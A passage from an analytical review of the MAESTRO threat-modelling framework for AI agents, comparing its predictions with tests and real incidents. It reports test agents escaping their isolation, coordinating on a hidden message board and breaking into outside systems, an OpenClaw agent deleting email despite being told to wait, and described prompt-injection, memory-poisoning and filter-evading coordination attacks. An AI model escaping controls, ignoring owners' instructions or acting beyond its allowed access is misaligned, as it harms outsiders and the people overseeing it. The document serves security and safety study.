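An outsider may also be able to poison the file without editing it directly. If the agent adds the attacks it detects to `history.json`, twenty noisy but harmless port scans (probes for open services) could fill the file with severe entries. The ElizaOS attackers planted false memories in a similar way, by sending the agent a message that it stored. Here the entries would be genuine, so a check for tampering would not reject them. Nobody has tested this on the network agent. Such a test would measure exploitability better than a manual edit does,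 because the attacker would need only the ability to send traffic.

The test may also belong under a different threat on the list. The researchers labelled it knowledge base poisoning, and their example of that threat is false threat intelligence that leads to a wrong classification. But the test changed the agent's record of past attacks, which seems closer to memory and context manipulation, which they define as poisoning the historical memory behind a decision. That threat started with a score of 12, and an exploitability of 3 would raise it to 18. The same successful attack could therefore support a score of 9, 12, 18 or 27, depending on which threat it belongs to and how much access the attacker has.

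### Two tables that disagree about layers

The mapping and the risk table give different main layers for four of the ten threats: instruction manipulation, memory and context manipulation, supply chain compromise and multi-agent exploitation. The secondary layers also differ, and only knowledge base poisoning has the same main and secondary layers in both.

The mapping spreads the threats over six layers, with at most two in each. The risk table puts five threats in L3 and none in L5, L6 or L7. If a company divided the work by layer, the people responsible for L7 would have two threats under the mapping and none under the risk table. Supply chain compromise would move from the security and compliance staff to the data team, although the attack and its remedy had not changed.

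A change in wording may explain part of the disagreement. The mapping describes instruction manipulation as altered commands from operators, which fits L7. The risk table lists the same item as "input-induced behavior manipulation", which is broader and could fit L3. Wording doesn't explain the other three items, whose names are essentially the same in both tables.

A third scheme appears in the paper's first list of threats, where the column for MAESTRO layers contains terms such as perception, reasoning, planning and memory. The literature review similarly gives MAESTRO layers for input, memory, reasoning, planning and action execution. Neither set matches the seven layers in Huang's framework, which Zambare and colleagues describe correctly later in the paper. The inconsistency is within one team's account of one agent, not between separate analysts, who might well disagree about where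 a threat belongs.

The conflicting tables weaken the claim that the study confirms MAESTRO as a way to map threats, because the study contains two different maps and doesn't test which is better. The test results are unaffected, since the dashboard slowed down and the recording grew longer regardless of which layer labels are used.

### The eight untested threats

Zambare and colleagues conclude that their findings support MAESTRO for prospective risk scoring, and they mark both tested risks as "validated". The tests show that heavy traffic can slow this agent and that false entries in its history can make it record for too long. These results are useful for understanding the prototype, but they provide very little evidence about the risk ranking.

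The two tests covered the threats with the highest and lowest scores on the list, 27 and 9, and both attacks succeeded. If the scores reliably predicted how easily an attack works, the one scored 9 should have been noticeably harder than the one scored 27, but the researchers described it as low-effort. Two tests are too few to reject the ranking, especially since the attackers started with different access, but the results don't confirm it either.

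A successful test attack can validate only part of a risk score. It can show that an attack is possible, how much damage follows and, if the researchers record the time and access required, how easy the attack is. It can't show how likely the attack is, because that depends on who wants to attack the agent and how often they try, and the researchers chose to run these attacks themselves.

Both tests made the agent use too much time and memory. Neither test involved misleading the language model about the traffic it was analysing. Chain-of-thought manipulation and planning exploitation, which both score 18, depend on misleading the model in this way. To test them, the researchers could hide an instruction in a web request or log entry and count how often the model calls an attack harmless. The results would depend on the model, as they did for browser agents, so a successful attack using the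 history file doesn't show that these attacks would work.

Multi-agent exploitation also scores 18, with a high rating for exploitability, but the prototype ran alone, so an attacker couldn't use one agent to sabotage another. The score may describe a future version with several agents, but then it shouldn't be ranked beside threats to the existing version. The ten threats don't include interception, even though some of the prototype's internal communication is unencrypted, according to the limitations section. Someone who can reach those channels might read or alter the data.

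Testing a ranking properly requires a different kind of study. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams at a British hospital analysed what could go wrong with the use of two antibiotics. The researchers compared the teams' description of the process with direct observation, and the predicted failures with the hospital's incident reports. Owners of a network agent could make similar comparisons after a year of operation.

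The attack paper's only version dates from 12 August 2025, when Zambare and colleagues described it as under review at a journal, and no published version seems to have followed. *NetMoniAI*, a companion paper from the same month with two more authors, appeared at a conference in 2025 but doesn't repeat the attacks on the agent. Its timing figures need some care, because it reports a complete response within five seconds of detecting an anomaly, although the recording alone took 25 seconds.

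*NetMoniAI* would still be a good place for a follow-up, because its code is public and, unlike the first prototype, it has several agents. Each agent monitors one node and sends reports to a central controller, which looks for coordinated attacks and can recommend changes in monitoring. Zambare and colleagues simulated eight nodes, one of which flooded two others with traffic, and the controller correctly identified the attacker and its victims. The attack targeted the network and did not tamper with the agents' reports. A researcher could instead take over one agent, have it report false attacks, and test whether the controller's advice makes the other seven record for longer.

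## What happened to deployed agents, compared with what the models predicted

OpenClaw is a harder test for threat models than the network-monitoring prototype because its users gave it their own email, files and passwords. Nobody depended on the prototype, and its builders chose which attacks to run. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on a home computer or rented server and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run shell commands, browse the web and send email. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in late 2025 as a hobby project called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot and then, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw.

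### Thirty thousand reachable control panels

Messages reach the agent through a program called the gateway, which also has a web control panel. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the security company Bitsight scanned the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February 2026 and found more than 30,000 panels on OpenClaw's default port.

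TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* gives the exact figures, 679 on the first day and 31,674 by the last, and describes the change as a climb. The larger number is a cumulative count of every distinct copy that Bitsight saw over the 13 days, including any since switched off, so it doesn't show a 47-fold rise in the number online at one time.

Two other companies got different totals from Bitsight's, but all three counts were in the tens of thousands. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports more than 21,000 exposed copies as of 31 January. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies at 28,663 internet addresses. Its count of copies is well above Bitsight's total, and its count of addresses is slightly below it.

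An exposed panel doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has been compromised. Since the January renaming, the software has required a password or token for remote connections, although Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Some people were still installing Moltbot, which could run without a password. Bitsight didn't try to enter strangers' panels, so nobody knows how many it could have controlled. SecurityScorecard linked 549 copies, about 1.4% of its total, to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw.

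Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway and received the first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the language model and attacked the gateway directly.

### Malicious skills and a deleted inbox

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders of instructions and code available from ClawHub, a public registry. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading or social media, and their documentation persuaded users to install malware.

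Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12% of the registry, and the number more than doubled within 15 days, according to TechTarget. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed the code. OpenClaw has since added automated scanning.

These figures count skills and don't show how many users were victims. Download numbers would be a poor substitute because they can be inflated. Jamieson O'Reilly did this with a backdoored skill he published as a demonstration. Many users downloaded it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. O'Reilly now advises the project on security and says that no perfectly secure set-up exists.

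The best-known accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting on her email, but it deleted hundreds of messages from her main inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The evidence is her own post on X, which doesn't show whether the agent lost the instruction or ignored it.

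### Huang's threat model of OpenClaw

*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), published on 20 February, applies MAESTRO to the OpenClaw codebase. It lists 39 threats, usually with the relevant source file, and rates 11 as critical, 12 as high, 13 as medium and 3 as low. It reports no attack tests. Its layer 6 (L6) covers matters such as who may message the agent, which is closer to the MAESTRO playbook's version than to Huang's 2025 list.

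The layers and ratings in the table are Huang's. The matches between events and threats are inferred from the wording of the two lists.

| Event | Nearest threats in Huang's list | Huang's rating | Nearest threat in OWASP's guide of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | Gateway binding exposure (L4) | Critical | T43, network exposure |
| Malicious skills | Skill code injection (L2) | Critical | T29, malicious plugin |
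| | Malicious plugin installation (L7) | Critical | |
| | Skill registry poisoning (L7) | Medium | |
| Email deleted against instructions | None | None | T19, unintended workflow |

On gateway exposure, Huang notes the safe default and an audit command that reports a gateway listening to other machines. Cruz explains that many panels ended up online anyway because users wanted to reach the assistant from anywhere. Some loosened the settings, and others put a relay program in front of the gateway. With a relay, the gateway still listens only to its own machine and every visitor appears to be local, so a check of the listening setting alone would find nothing wrong.

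Huang also writes that the length of access tokens meets security thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with a one-letter token. He may have meant only the tokens the software generates, or the developers may have changed the rule after Cruz's test.

His one cross-layer chain starts at the gateway (L4), passes through stored conversations (L2) and the model (L1), and ends with the attacker controlling further agents (L3 and L7). Cruz needed far fewer steps on his own installation. He opened the control panel and asked the agent for an API key, and it searched the machine until it found one. An attacker who wants passwords has little reason to poison a conversation history if the agent will look for them when asked.

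### What a match is worth

OWASP published threats T29 and T43 nine months before anyone counted exposed OpenClaw panels. It listed them for ElizaOS and MCP, but both fit OpenClaw well. The malicious OpenClaw skills stole cryptocurrency wallets, much as in the ElizaOS scenario.

However, OWASP's numbering runs to T47, and a list that long will match almost any event. If each entry independently had a 5% chance of loosely fitting an arbitrary security failure, the chance that at least one fitted would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁷, or about 91%. The real entries overlap, so this figure is only illustrative, but a match found after the event is weak evidence of foresight. Matching a layer is even weaker evidence, because the seven layers are supposed to cover the whole system.

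The two threats, open servers and malicious add-ons, also existed long before language models, so an analyst could have found them without MAESTRO. OpenClaw's own threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework*, follows MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and is organised by the attacker's tactics. It also lists scanning for exposed gateways. MITRE (2026) published its own investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February.

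Ranking the right threat high for this particular system before the event would have been much more impressive. Huang's analysis appeared 12 days after Bitsight's scans ended, so it can't count as a prediction of what they found. It does show how he ranked the threats when the early evidence was already public.

Huang rated gateway exposure critical, the top rating, as one would hope. But 11 of the 39 threats are critical, so a threat chosen at random would have a 28% chance of that rating. Malicious skills match three entries. If Huang had assigned the same ratings at random, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the three was critical (1 − (28 × 27 × 26)/(39 × 38 × 37)). The entry that fits best, because it names ClawHub, is rated only medium, although ThaiCERT had reported the malicious skills 16 days earlier.

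Huang's list has no counterpart to Yue's accident, because it always attributes tool misuse to an attacker. OWASP's T19, the skipped validation step in the expense case, fits better because it needs no attacker. The same remedy would work for email, where the deletion tool could require a record of the owner's confirmation before running.

SecuraAI's *Project Feral* (2026), a second MAESTRO analysis of OpenClaw from the same month, lists only ten threats. It rates three as critical, including hijacking the agent's goal through prompt injection, as Project Feral's *Phase I Research* (2026) explains. Huang also rates prompt injection as critical. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine singled out memory poisoning as the danger that Moltbot's persistent memory created.

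Exposed panels and malicious skills dominated the early reports instead. The analysts may have ranked the threats badly, but some failures are also much easier for outsiders to see. Anyone can scan the internet for exposed panels or check a public registry for malicious skills. A successful prompt injection or a false memory may leave traces only in one user's private files. The public record therefore probably overstates threats at L4 and L7 and understates those at L1 and L2.

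### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Both companies had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI intended to isolate its test agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got around these controls through a shared internal service and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR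 concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The attack gained the agents nothing because the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to bypass.

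Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, in six test runs, in which models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious incident, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The third model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

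Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a related case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access for a test. The model took unauthorised actions there.

### Which layer failed

*MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) assigned the July incidents to layers on 13 August, before most of the detailed findings appeared. The table separates Huang's assignments from those inferred from MAESTRO's definitions and the later evidence.

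| Incident | Layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents | L4 exploited, L1 misaligned, L6 removed | Huang |
| Anthropic's test agents | L4 misconfigured, L5 mismatched, L1 mistaken | Huang |
| Anthropic's test agents, after its reassessment | L4 misconfigured, L1 misaligned as well as mistaken | Inferred |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | L1, with no sign of an accidental opening in L4 | Inferred |
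| Yue's deleted email | L1 chose the deletion, L3 ran it without confirmation | Inferred |

Huang uses "L5 mismatched" to mean that the test's instructions contradicted the actual network, and "L6 removed" to refer to the safeguards that the companies had switched off. He finds that both sets of incidents involve all seven layers, so a list of affected layers can't distinguish them. The useful part of his analysis is the description of what went wrong in each layer, which led him to call Anthropic's case an operations failure and OpenAI's an alignment failure, with fixes that "barely overlap".

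That contrast has since weakened. At first, Anthropic also considered its incidents closer to an operational failure. It later found two forms of misalignment in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task despite possible harm. It also wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. In experiments with the model that published the malicious software, clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

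Anthropic's experiments show how much L1 contributed better than any mapping does. In a simulated version of the malicious-software test, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Changing the model therefore made harmful actions less frequent but didn't eliminate them. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On this evidence, a team could reasonably fix L4 first, even though L1 also failed.

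OpenAI reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, so Huang's claim that neither company's own monitoring noticed anything also needs correcting. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A mistaken decision by staff doesn't fit neatly into any of MAESTRO's seven layers, and a better detector might not have prevented it.

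### The agent and its test environment as sources of harm

Most of the case studies treat the agent as something that an outsider attacks or deceives. All ten threats to the network-monitoring agent are of this kind, as are the threats to OpenClaw that involve its tools. OWASP's base catalogue does include misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), and the expense case includes several failures without an attacker. The idea that an agent can go wrong without an attacker was therefore available in 2025, but the analysts who applied MAESTRO to particular systems made little use of it.

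The title of OWASP's T38, emergent collusion, fits OpenAI's message board, but the scenario it describes is a market crash. A reader who planned for that scenario would have set trading limits and would have had no reason to look for hidden messages between test agents.

None of the case studies examines the environment in which developers test an agent. Huang's list for OpenClaw includes missing safety evaluations as a threat, with automated attack tests as the recommended remedy. The July incidents show that such tests can harm outsiders. Anthropic now similarly says that an advanced agent is a substantial threat even inside a test range that may appear low-risk because it has only fictional targets and no sensitive information.

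An analyst can include this threat by checking each trust boundary in both directions. For a shop's refund agent, analysts usually ask whether a customer's message could cause the agent to make a payment. For a test environment, they also have to ask what the agent could reach if it tried to get out, including through infrastructure services that staff consider harmless.

### What incident records leave out

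Near misses seldom become public unless something worse follows. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Outsiders would probably never have heard about this without the attack. METR can't confirm these early signs because its investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. Even for that week, it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

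Other incidents go undetected because nobody looks for them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic started searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such incidents systematically. An ordinary OpenClaw user who loses some email has even less reason to report it.

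The number of records is also a poor measure of harm. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry in a public incident monitor, but it covers tens of thousands of systems. An incident involving only one inbox, such as Yue's, could also have its own entry.

Records of failures also don't show how many deployments were safe. Bitsight counted 31,674 exposed copies of OpenClaw, but nobody has published a reliable count of all installations. If there were 50,000, 63% would be exposed, which would suggest that the software leads most users to expose their copies by mistake. If there were a million, about 3% would be exposed, which would suggest that a small minority ignored the warnings.

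Anthropic is unusual in giving a total, but the rate depends heavily on which total one uses. Its July disclosure identified six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The later search found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Assessing the danger of a misconfigured test requires the number of hacking tests in which the internet was open. The rate among those could be far higher than either figure.

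## What the layers add, and how repeatable the results are

MAESTRO's seven layers are meant to help an analyst in three ways. Working through all of them should prompt the analyst to examine parts of an agent that they would otherwise skip. Assigning a threat to a layer should show where it is, and comparing layers should reveal chains in which one failure causes others. The case studies support the first claim fairly well, the second only in part, and the third hardly at all.

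### What STRIDE alone would probably have found

Zambare and colleagues argue that the established methods STRIDE and PASTA can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. Habler and colleagues write that traditional methods often fall short for agents. Neither team reports trying an older method on its own system.

The table matches each of eight findings from the case studies to the STRIDE category that fits it best. The matches are inferences, and they make STRIDE look somewhat more effective than it is, because placing a known attack in a category is easier than thinking of the attack beforehand.

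| Finding | Nearest STRIDE category | Would STRIDE alone probably reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login for the expense agent's accounting account | Spoofing | Yes |
| Expense agent invents a rule and then finds support for it | None fits well | No |
| Forged conversation history in ElizaOS's memory | Tampering | Yes, if the diagram shows that all users share one store |
| Chat message that leads to a shell command | Elevation of privilege | Yes |
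| Browser Use misreads a web address | Elevation of privilege | Only the need for a check; finding the error took a code review |
| False entries in the network agent's history file | Tampering | Yes |
| OpenClaw control panels open to the internet | Spoofing | Yes |
| Email deleted against the owner's instructions | None fits well | No |

The two findings that STRIDE would probably miss don't involve an attacker. Adding layers doesn't fix this by itself, since Huang's layered list for OpenClaw also missed the deleted email. A threat list that includes ordinary mistakes seems to help, whether or not it is sorted by layer.

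The layers are more useful for parts of the system that a data-flow diagram tends to leave out. A diagram of the flows between a user, a model and a website would probably omit Browser Use's debugging port, which its reviewers listed under L4. Missing monitoring is also easy to overlook, because an agent works just as well without logs and nothing in the diagram looks wrong. L5 prompts the analyst to ask who would notice a bad refund.

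Bishop Fox suggests choosing the method based on how connected the agent is, and gives the example of an agent that books business flights. The simple version uses only an internal database of approved vendors and staff profiles. Replacing that agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE is enough. The larger version also deals with outside flight vendors and the company's approval system, and Bishop Fox analyses it using MAESTRO's layers.

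Bishop Fox's layered example identifies eight threats, from a compromised software library (L3) to a vendor's reply instructing the agent to skip approval (L7). Seven fit a STRIDE category fairly easily. The exception is a misunderstood request, such as when the agent books the right route in the wrong year because the fares are lower. Because Bishop Fox changed the system and the method at the same time, the example can't show which change produced the extra threats.

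### The nearest thing to a controlled comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared human analysts using MAESTRO with others using a different method on the same agent. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Beyond the Mandate*. They studied AP2, Google's protocol for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol.

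STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat scenarios, which a second language model compared with the 48 threats in the catalogue. After the researchers made one correction, 19 of the 48 had a full match, 13 had a partial match and 16 had none. Two outside security specialists judged those 16 to be valid threats that didn't duplicate the rest. Every STRIDE-GPT scenario matched something in the catalogue.

The result favours MAESTRO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the layers. Aviv and colleagues also worked through five phases of a payment, 11 attack surfaces and four kinds of attacker, any of which could have led them to a threat that STRIDE-GPT missed. STRIDE-GPT produced exactly 24 scenarios in four of its five runs, so it may have stopped at a set number rather than run out of threats. The researchers checked the proposed matches by hand but not the 16 failures to match, so any mistakes in those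 16 would count against STRIDE.

STRIDE-GPT missed four of the ten threats that involve manipulating the agent and four of the seven about accountability. This is a little surprising, because if its main weakness were the language model's behaviour, most of the missed threats should involve manipulation. At least two of the missed accountability threats concern evidence for settling disputes, which STRIDE's repudiation category should cover, so a person using STRIDE carefully might have found them.

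Aviv and colleagues couldn't include *ASTRIDE* because they found no public materials for reproducing its analysis. Including it would have been useful, since its one extra category is much easier to learn than seven layers.

### Chains inside a single layer

Aviv and colleagues assigned every threat to a layer and then demonstrated several attacks on a test system they built. In one, a camera store and its competitor sell through the same payments platform. All the agents on the platform reach their tools through shared MCP servers. The competitor registers a tool under almost the same name as the official price-quote tool. Some shopping agents call it by mistake, and their requests reveal the identifiers of live transactions. The competitor then uses an identifier to call tools reserved for the service that issues payment credentials. That service accepts the call because it arrives over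 a legitimate connection.

The researchers put both steps in L3, so an analyst looking for failures that pass from one layer to another would have no reason to connect them. But the attack crosses trust boundaries, first between the shopping agent and the competitor's server, then between the competitor and the credential service. The remedies belong at those boundaries. The shopping agent should accept each tool only from one approved server, and every call should carry a signature that identifies the caller's role.

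Their other chain has three steps, in L1, L1 and L3. A software update loosens the instructions for the part of the agent that checks the user's consent. A merchant then claims in its catalogue that a $50 camera may need a limit of $80, and the merchant's tool returns a price range up to that amount. The user approves the higher limit, and the merchant charges $80. A reader learns little about what happened from the layer numbers, and far more from knowing that the update came from the agent's own developer and the other two inputs from the merchant.

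Earlier case studies fit the same pattern. The ElizaOS memory attack crossed a boundary between users, and the network-monitoring researchers noticed their chain only after testing. Analysts described chains by layer for the expense agent and OpenClaw, but those chains remain untested.

### Following the attack instead

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) traces an attack through five zones of the agent: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication with other agents. For the refund agent, an analyst might begin with a complaint that contains a hidden instruction. The model changes its plan, calls the payment tool, saves a note that the customer is trusted, and passes that note to the agent that handles exchanges. In each zone, the analyst asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed.

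The analyst then turns the most dangerous paths into attack trees, diagrams that show which steps an attacker must combine and which are alternatives. If every route to a false refund goes through the payment tool, a check there protects against all of them. Schneider also looks for sessions that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, and recommends removing one of the three. He goes through MAESTRO's seven layers only at the end, to see whether the analysis has left out part of the architecture.

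Schneider objects to the way people usually apply STRIDE. He describes an office assistant whose email, document retrieval, model and tools each pass a separate STRIDE review. Attackers could exploit EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot, without any click from the user, through a sequence of steps that each looked legitimate. Schneider concedes that STRIDE catches such an attack when the analyst applies it to the whole path, but an analyst who examines the parts one at a time can miss it. Filling in MAESTRO's layers one at a time can lead to the same mistake.

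The zones follow the agent's activity, so they have no obvious place for logs or server configuration. An attack on the refund agent can succeed without touching the logs, so an analyst tracing it might never think about them. The final check of the layers fills this gap, and on present evidence that is probably the best use for the layers. Schneider bases his method on his own consulting work and gives no measurements, so it has no better experimental support than MAESTRO.

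### Failures between cooperating agents

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose 17 classes of threat, nearly all of which arise when agents work together. They judge that OWASP's guide partly covers seven of these and omits the other ten. In "reasoning collapse", for instance, a planning agent gives an executing agent a goal so vague that the executor tries the wrong tools. In "emergent covert coordination", agents develop signals that let them get past a content filter.

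Another class is "unsafe delegation escalation". Suppose the shop splits its refund agent into a planner, an executor that makes payments, and a verifier that is only meant to check them. The developer gives all three the same permissions. The verifier notices that a refund is £10 short and pays the difference itself instead of reporting the error. Nobody checks that second payment, because the verifier made it.

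The gap in OWASP's coverage may be narrower than "not covered" suggests, because privilege compromise (T3) in its base catalogue comes close to covering the problem, as does STRIDE's elevation of privilege. A layered analysis could still miss the problem because all three agents use the same framework and the same kind of account, and each looks reasonable on its own. To find it, the analyst has to compare what each agent can do with what its role requires.

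Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt present their classes as additions to MAESTRO's taxonomy, but they don't assign any of them to a layer in their tables. They suggest tests, such as corrupting messages between agents or planting misinformation in one agent and measuring how far it spreads. They don't report testing the extended list itself. Other researchers' experiments can show that some of these failures occur, but not that an analyst using the extended list would find more of them in a real system.

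### Would two teams choose the same layer?

Nobody seems to have measured how often separate analysts assign a threat to the same MAESTRO layer, but published examples show inconsistency even within a single source. A single team produced the conflicting tables for the network-monitoring agent, and Bishop Fox treats the booking agent's excessive permissions as an L6 problem in one passage and an L4 problem in another.

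Misleading text from a seller can be assigned to three different layers. Bishop Fox's article assigns it to L2 if it arrives in a file and to L7 if it arrives in a vendor's reply. Aviv and colleagues assign it to L1 because the attack depends on how the model responds.

The choice of layer often makes no difference. The booking agent should have read-only access to the approval database whether its excessive permissions are classed as L4 or L6. The choice matters more when it influences the remedy. Someone who classes misleading text as an L1 problem may look for a more resistant model, while someone who classes it as L2 may concentrate on cleaning the files. Aviv and colleagues label the threat L1 but don't limit the remedy to the model. They include a rule outside it that lets a merchant's text report a price but not raise the user's spending limit.

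The label also matters if a company compares the number of threats in each layer from year to year, because a drop in L3 could simply mean that a new analyst labels the same threats L7.

Written rules might improve consistency. Aviv and colleagues use L1 only for threats that depend on the model's behaviour, and classify changes to tools by the object the attacker alters. They don't report whether anyone else using these rules reached the same labels.

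A similar task suggests that people might agree reasonably well when assigning attacks to layers. For *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators marked the attack techniques in each sentence of a set of security reports. They had trained on examples and used a guideline that covered recurring difficult cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Layers may be harder to agree on, because one attack can involve several of them.

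### Would they find the same threats?

Analyses that label the same threat differently are less of a problem than analyses that list different threats. The closest thing to a repeated MAESTRO analysis is a pair of threat models for OpenClaw from February 2026, in which Huang listed 39 threats and SecuraAI listed ten. The two models may have had different scopes, so the gap doesn't measure reliability, but a company that commissioned only one would have had a very different picture depending on which it chose.

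Research on conventional software also suggests that results depend heavily on who does the analysis. In *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, Mead (2018) describes a study with more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals. Teams applied three methods to a drone and an aircraft maintenance application.

| Method | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Great variation between teams |
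| Security Cards, a deck of prompts for brainstorming | 23 | Most types of threat found, with substantial variation |
| Persona non Grata, in which analysts invent attackers and work out their methods | 17 | Most consistent, but narrowest in focus |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. If that also holds for agents, a single team will miss many threats whichever framework it uses, and adding a second team may uncover more of them than adding a second framework.

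Experienced analysts differ as well. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of automotive experts six hours each to analyse the same design for an app that updates a vehicle's control units. One team used ordinary STRIDE. The other used a variant in which analysts first choose the most important assets and then consider only threats to those. The second team found twice as many high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Because only one team used each method, the difference could be due to the people.

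The order in which analysts go through a diagram may matter less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each element of a diagram with teams that examined each interaction between elements. The teams that examined interactions did better, but *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the difference in productivity and precision was not significant. MAESTRO changes more than the order, because each of its layers has its own list of threats. Still, the result is a reason to measure whether a new arrangement finds more threats before accepting that it does.

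MAESTRO is now in much the same position as STRIDE once was. STRIDE became popular before anyone had measured how much effort it took or how well it worked, as Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen noted in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, which set out to measure both with 57 students.

### Agreement on severity

Analysts agree much more often when somebody else has already identified the threat. Aviv and colleagues had eight people from academia and industry each rate 15 threats from their catalogue with AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Of the 120 ratings, 111 fell in the same severity band as the original score. Pairs of raters chose the same band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a wide 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.98.

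Part of the agreement comes from the way the score works. For these threats it was

AIVSS = 0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2

where *C* is the ordinary CVSS severity score and *A* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and use of memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The 0.97 applies to attacks that researchers have demonstrated but that nobody has yet seen in production. Changing one factor from 0 to 1 therefore moves the score by less than half a point. When several agents can reuse a payment authorisation at once, for example, the score rises only from 6.3 to 6.7. The medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so raters can disagree on several factors and still choose the same band.

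The questionnaire also specified how the system was deployed. That removed a likely source of disagreement, judging by the conflicting scores for the Browser Use allowlist flaw. The raters didn't have to find threats or assign them to layers, so the result doesn't measure how repeatable those steps are.

Experts can also agree and still be wrong about which risks matter most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of risks with a ranking based on incident records. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so their agreement could be no better than chance. The incident records are incomplete, so the experts may be right where the rankings differ.

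### Who wrote the case studies

Huang created MAESTRO and has an obvious interest in its success. The author lists divide the main MAESTRO studies fairly neatly.

| Subject | Is Huang an author? | Basis of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API | Yes | Documentation |
| A2A protocol (two studies) | Yes | Specification |
| AAGATE | Yes | The authors' own design |
| Assistant with five tools | Yes | Automated code scan |
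| OpenClaw (39 threats) | Yes | Source code |
| Incidents of July 2026 | Yes | Published accounts |
| Browser Use | No | Code review and a demonstrated attack |
| Network-monitoring agent | No | Attacks on a prototype |
| AP2 | No | Attacks on a test system |

OWASP's multi-agent guide is harder to classify because an organisation published it, but it adopts Huang's layers. Shad Malloy, a consultant at Bishop Fox, wrote the company's article. The attacks on ElizaOS's memory came from researchers who didn't use MAESTRO.

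Huang wrote none of the three studies that demonstrated attacks, so his interest in the framework can't explain their results. But the teams did have an interest in their own work. Zambare and colleagues judged their own risk ranking, and Aviv and colleagues compared STRIDE-GPT with a catalogue they had written. All three teams also started from Huang's framework, so similarities between their threat lists are weak evidence that the lists are complete.

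## How to scope and run an assessment

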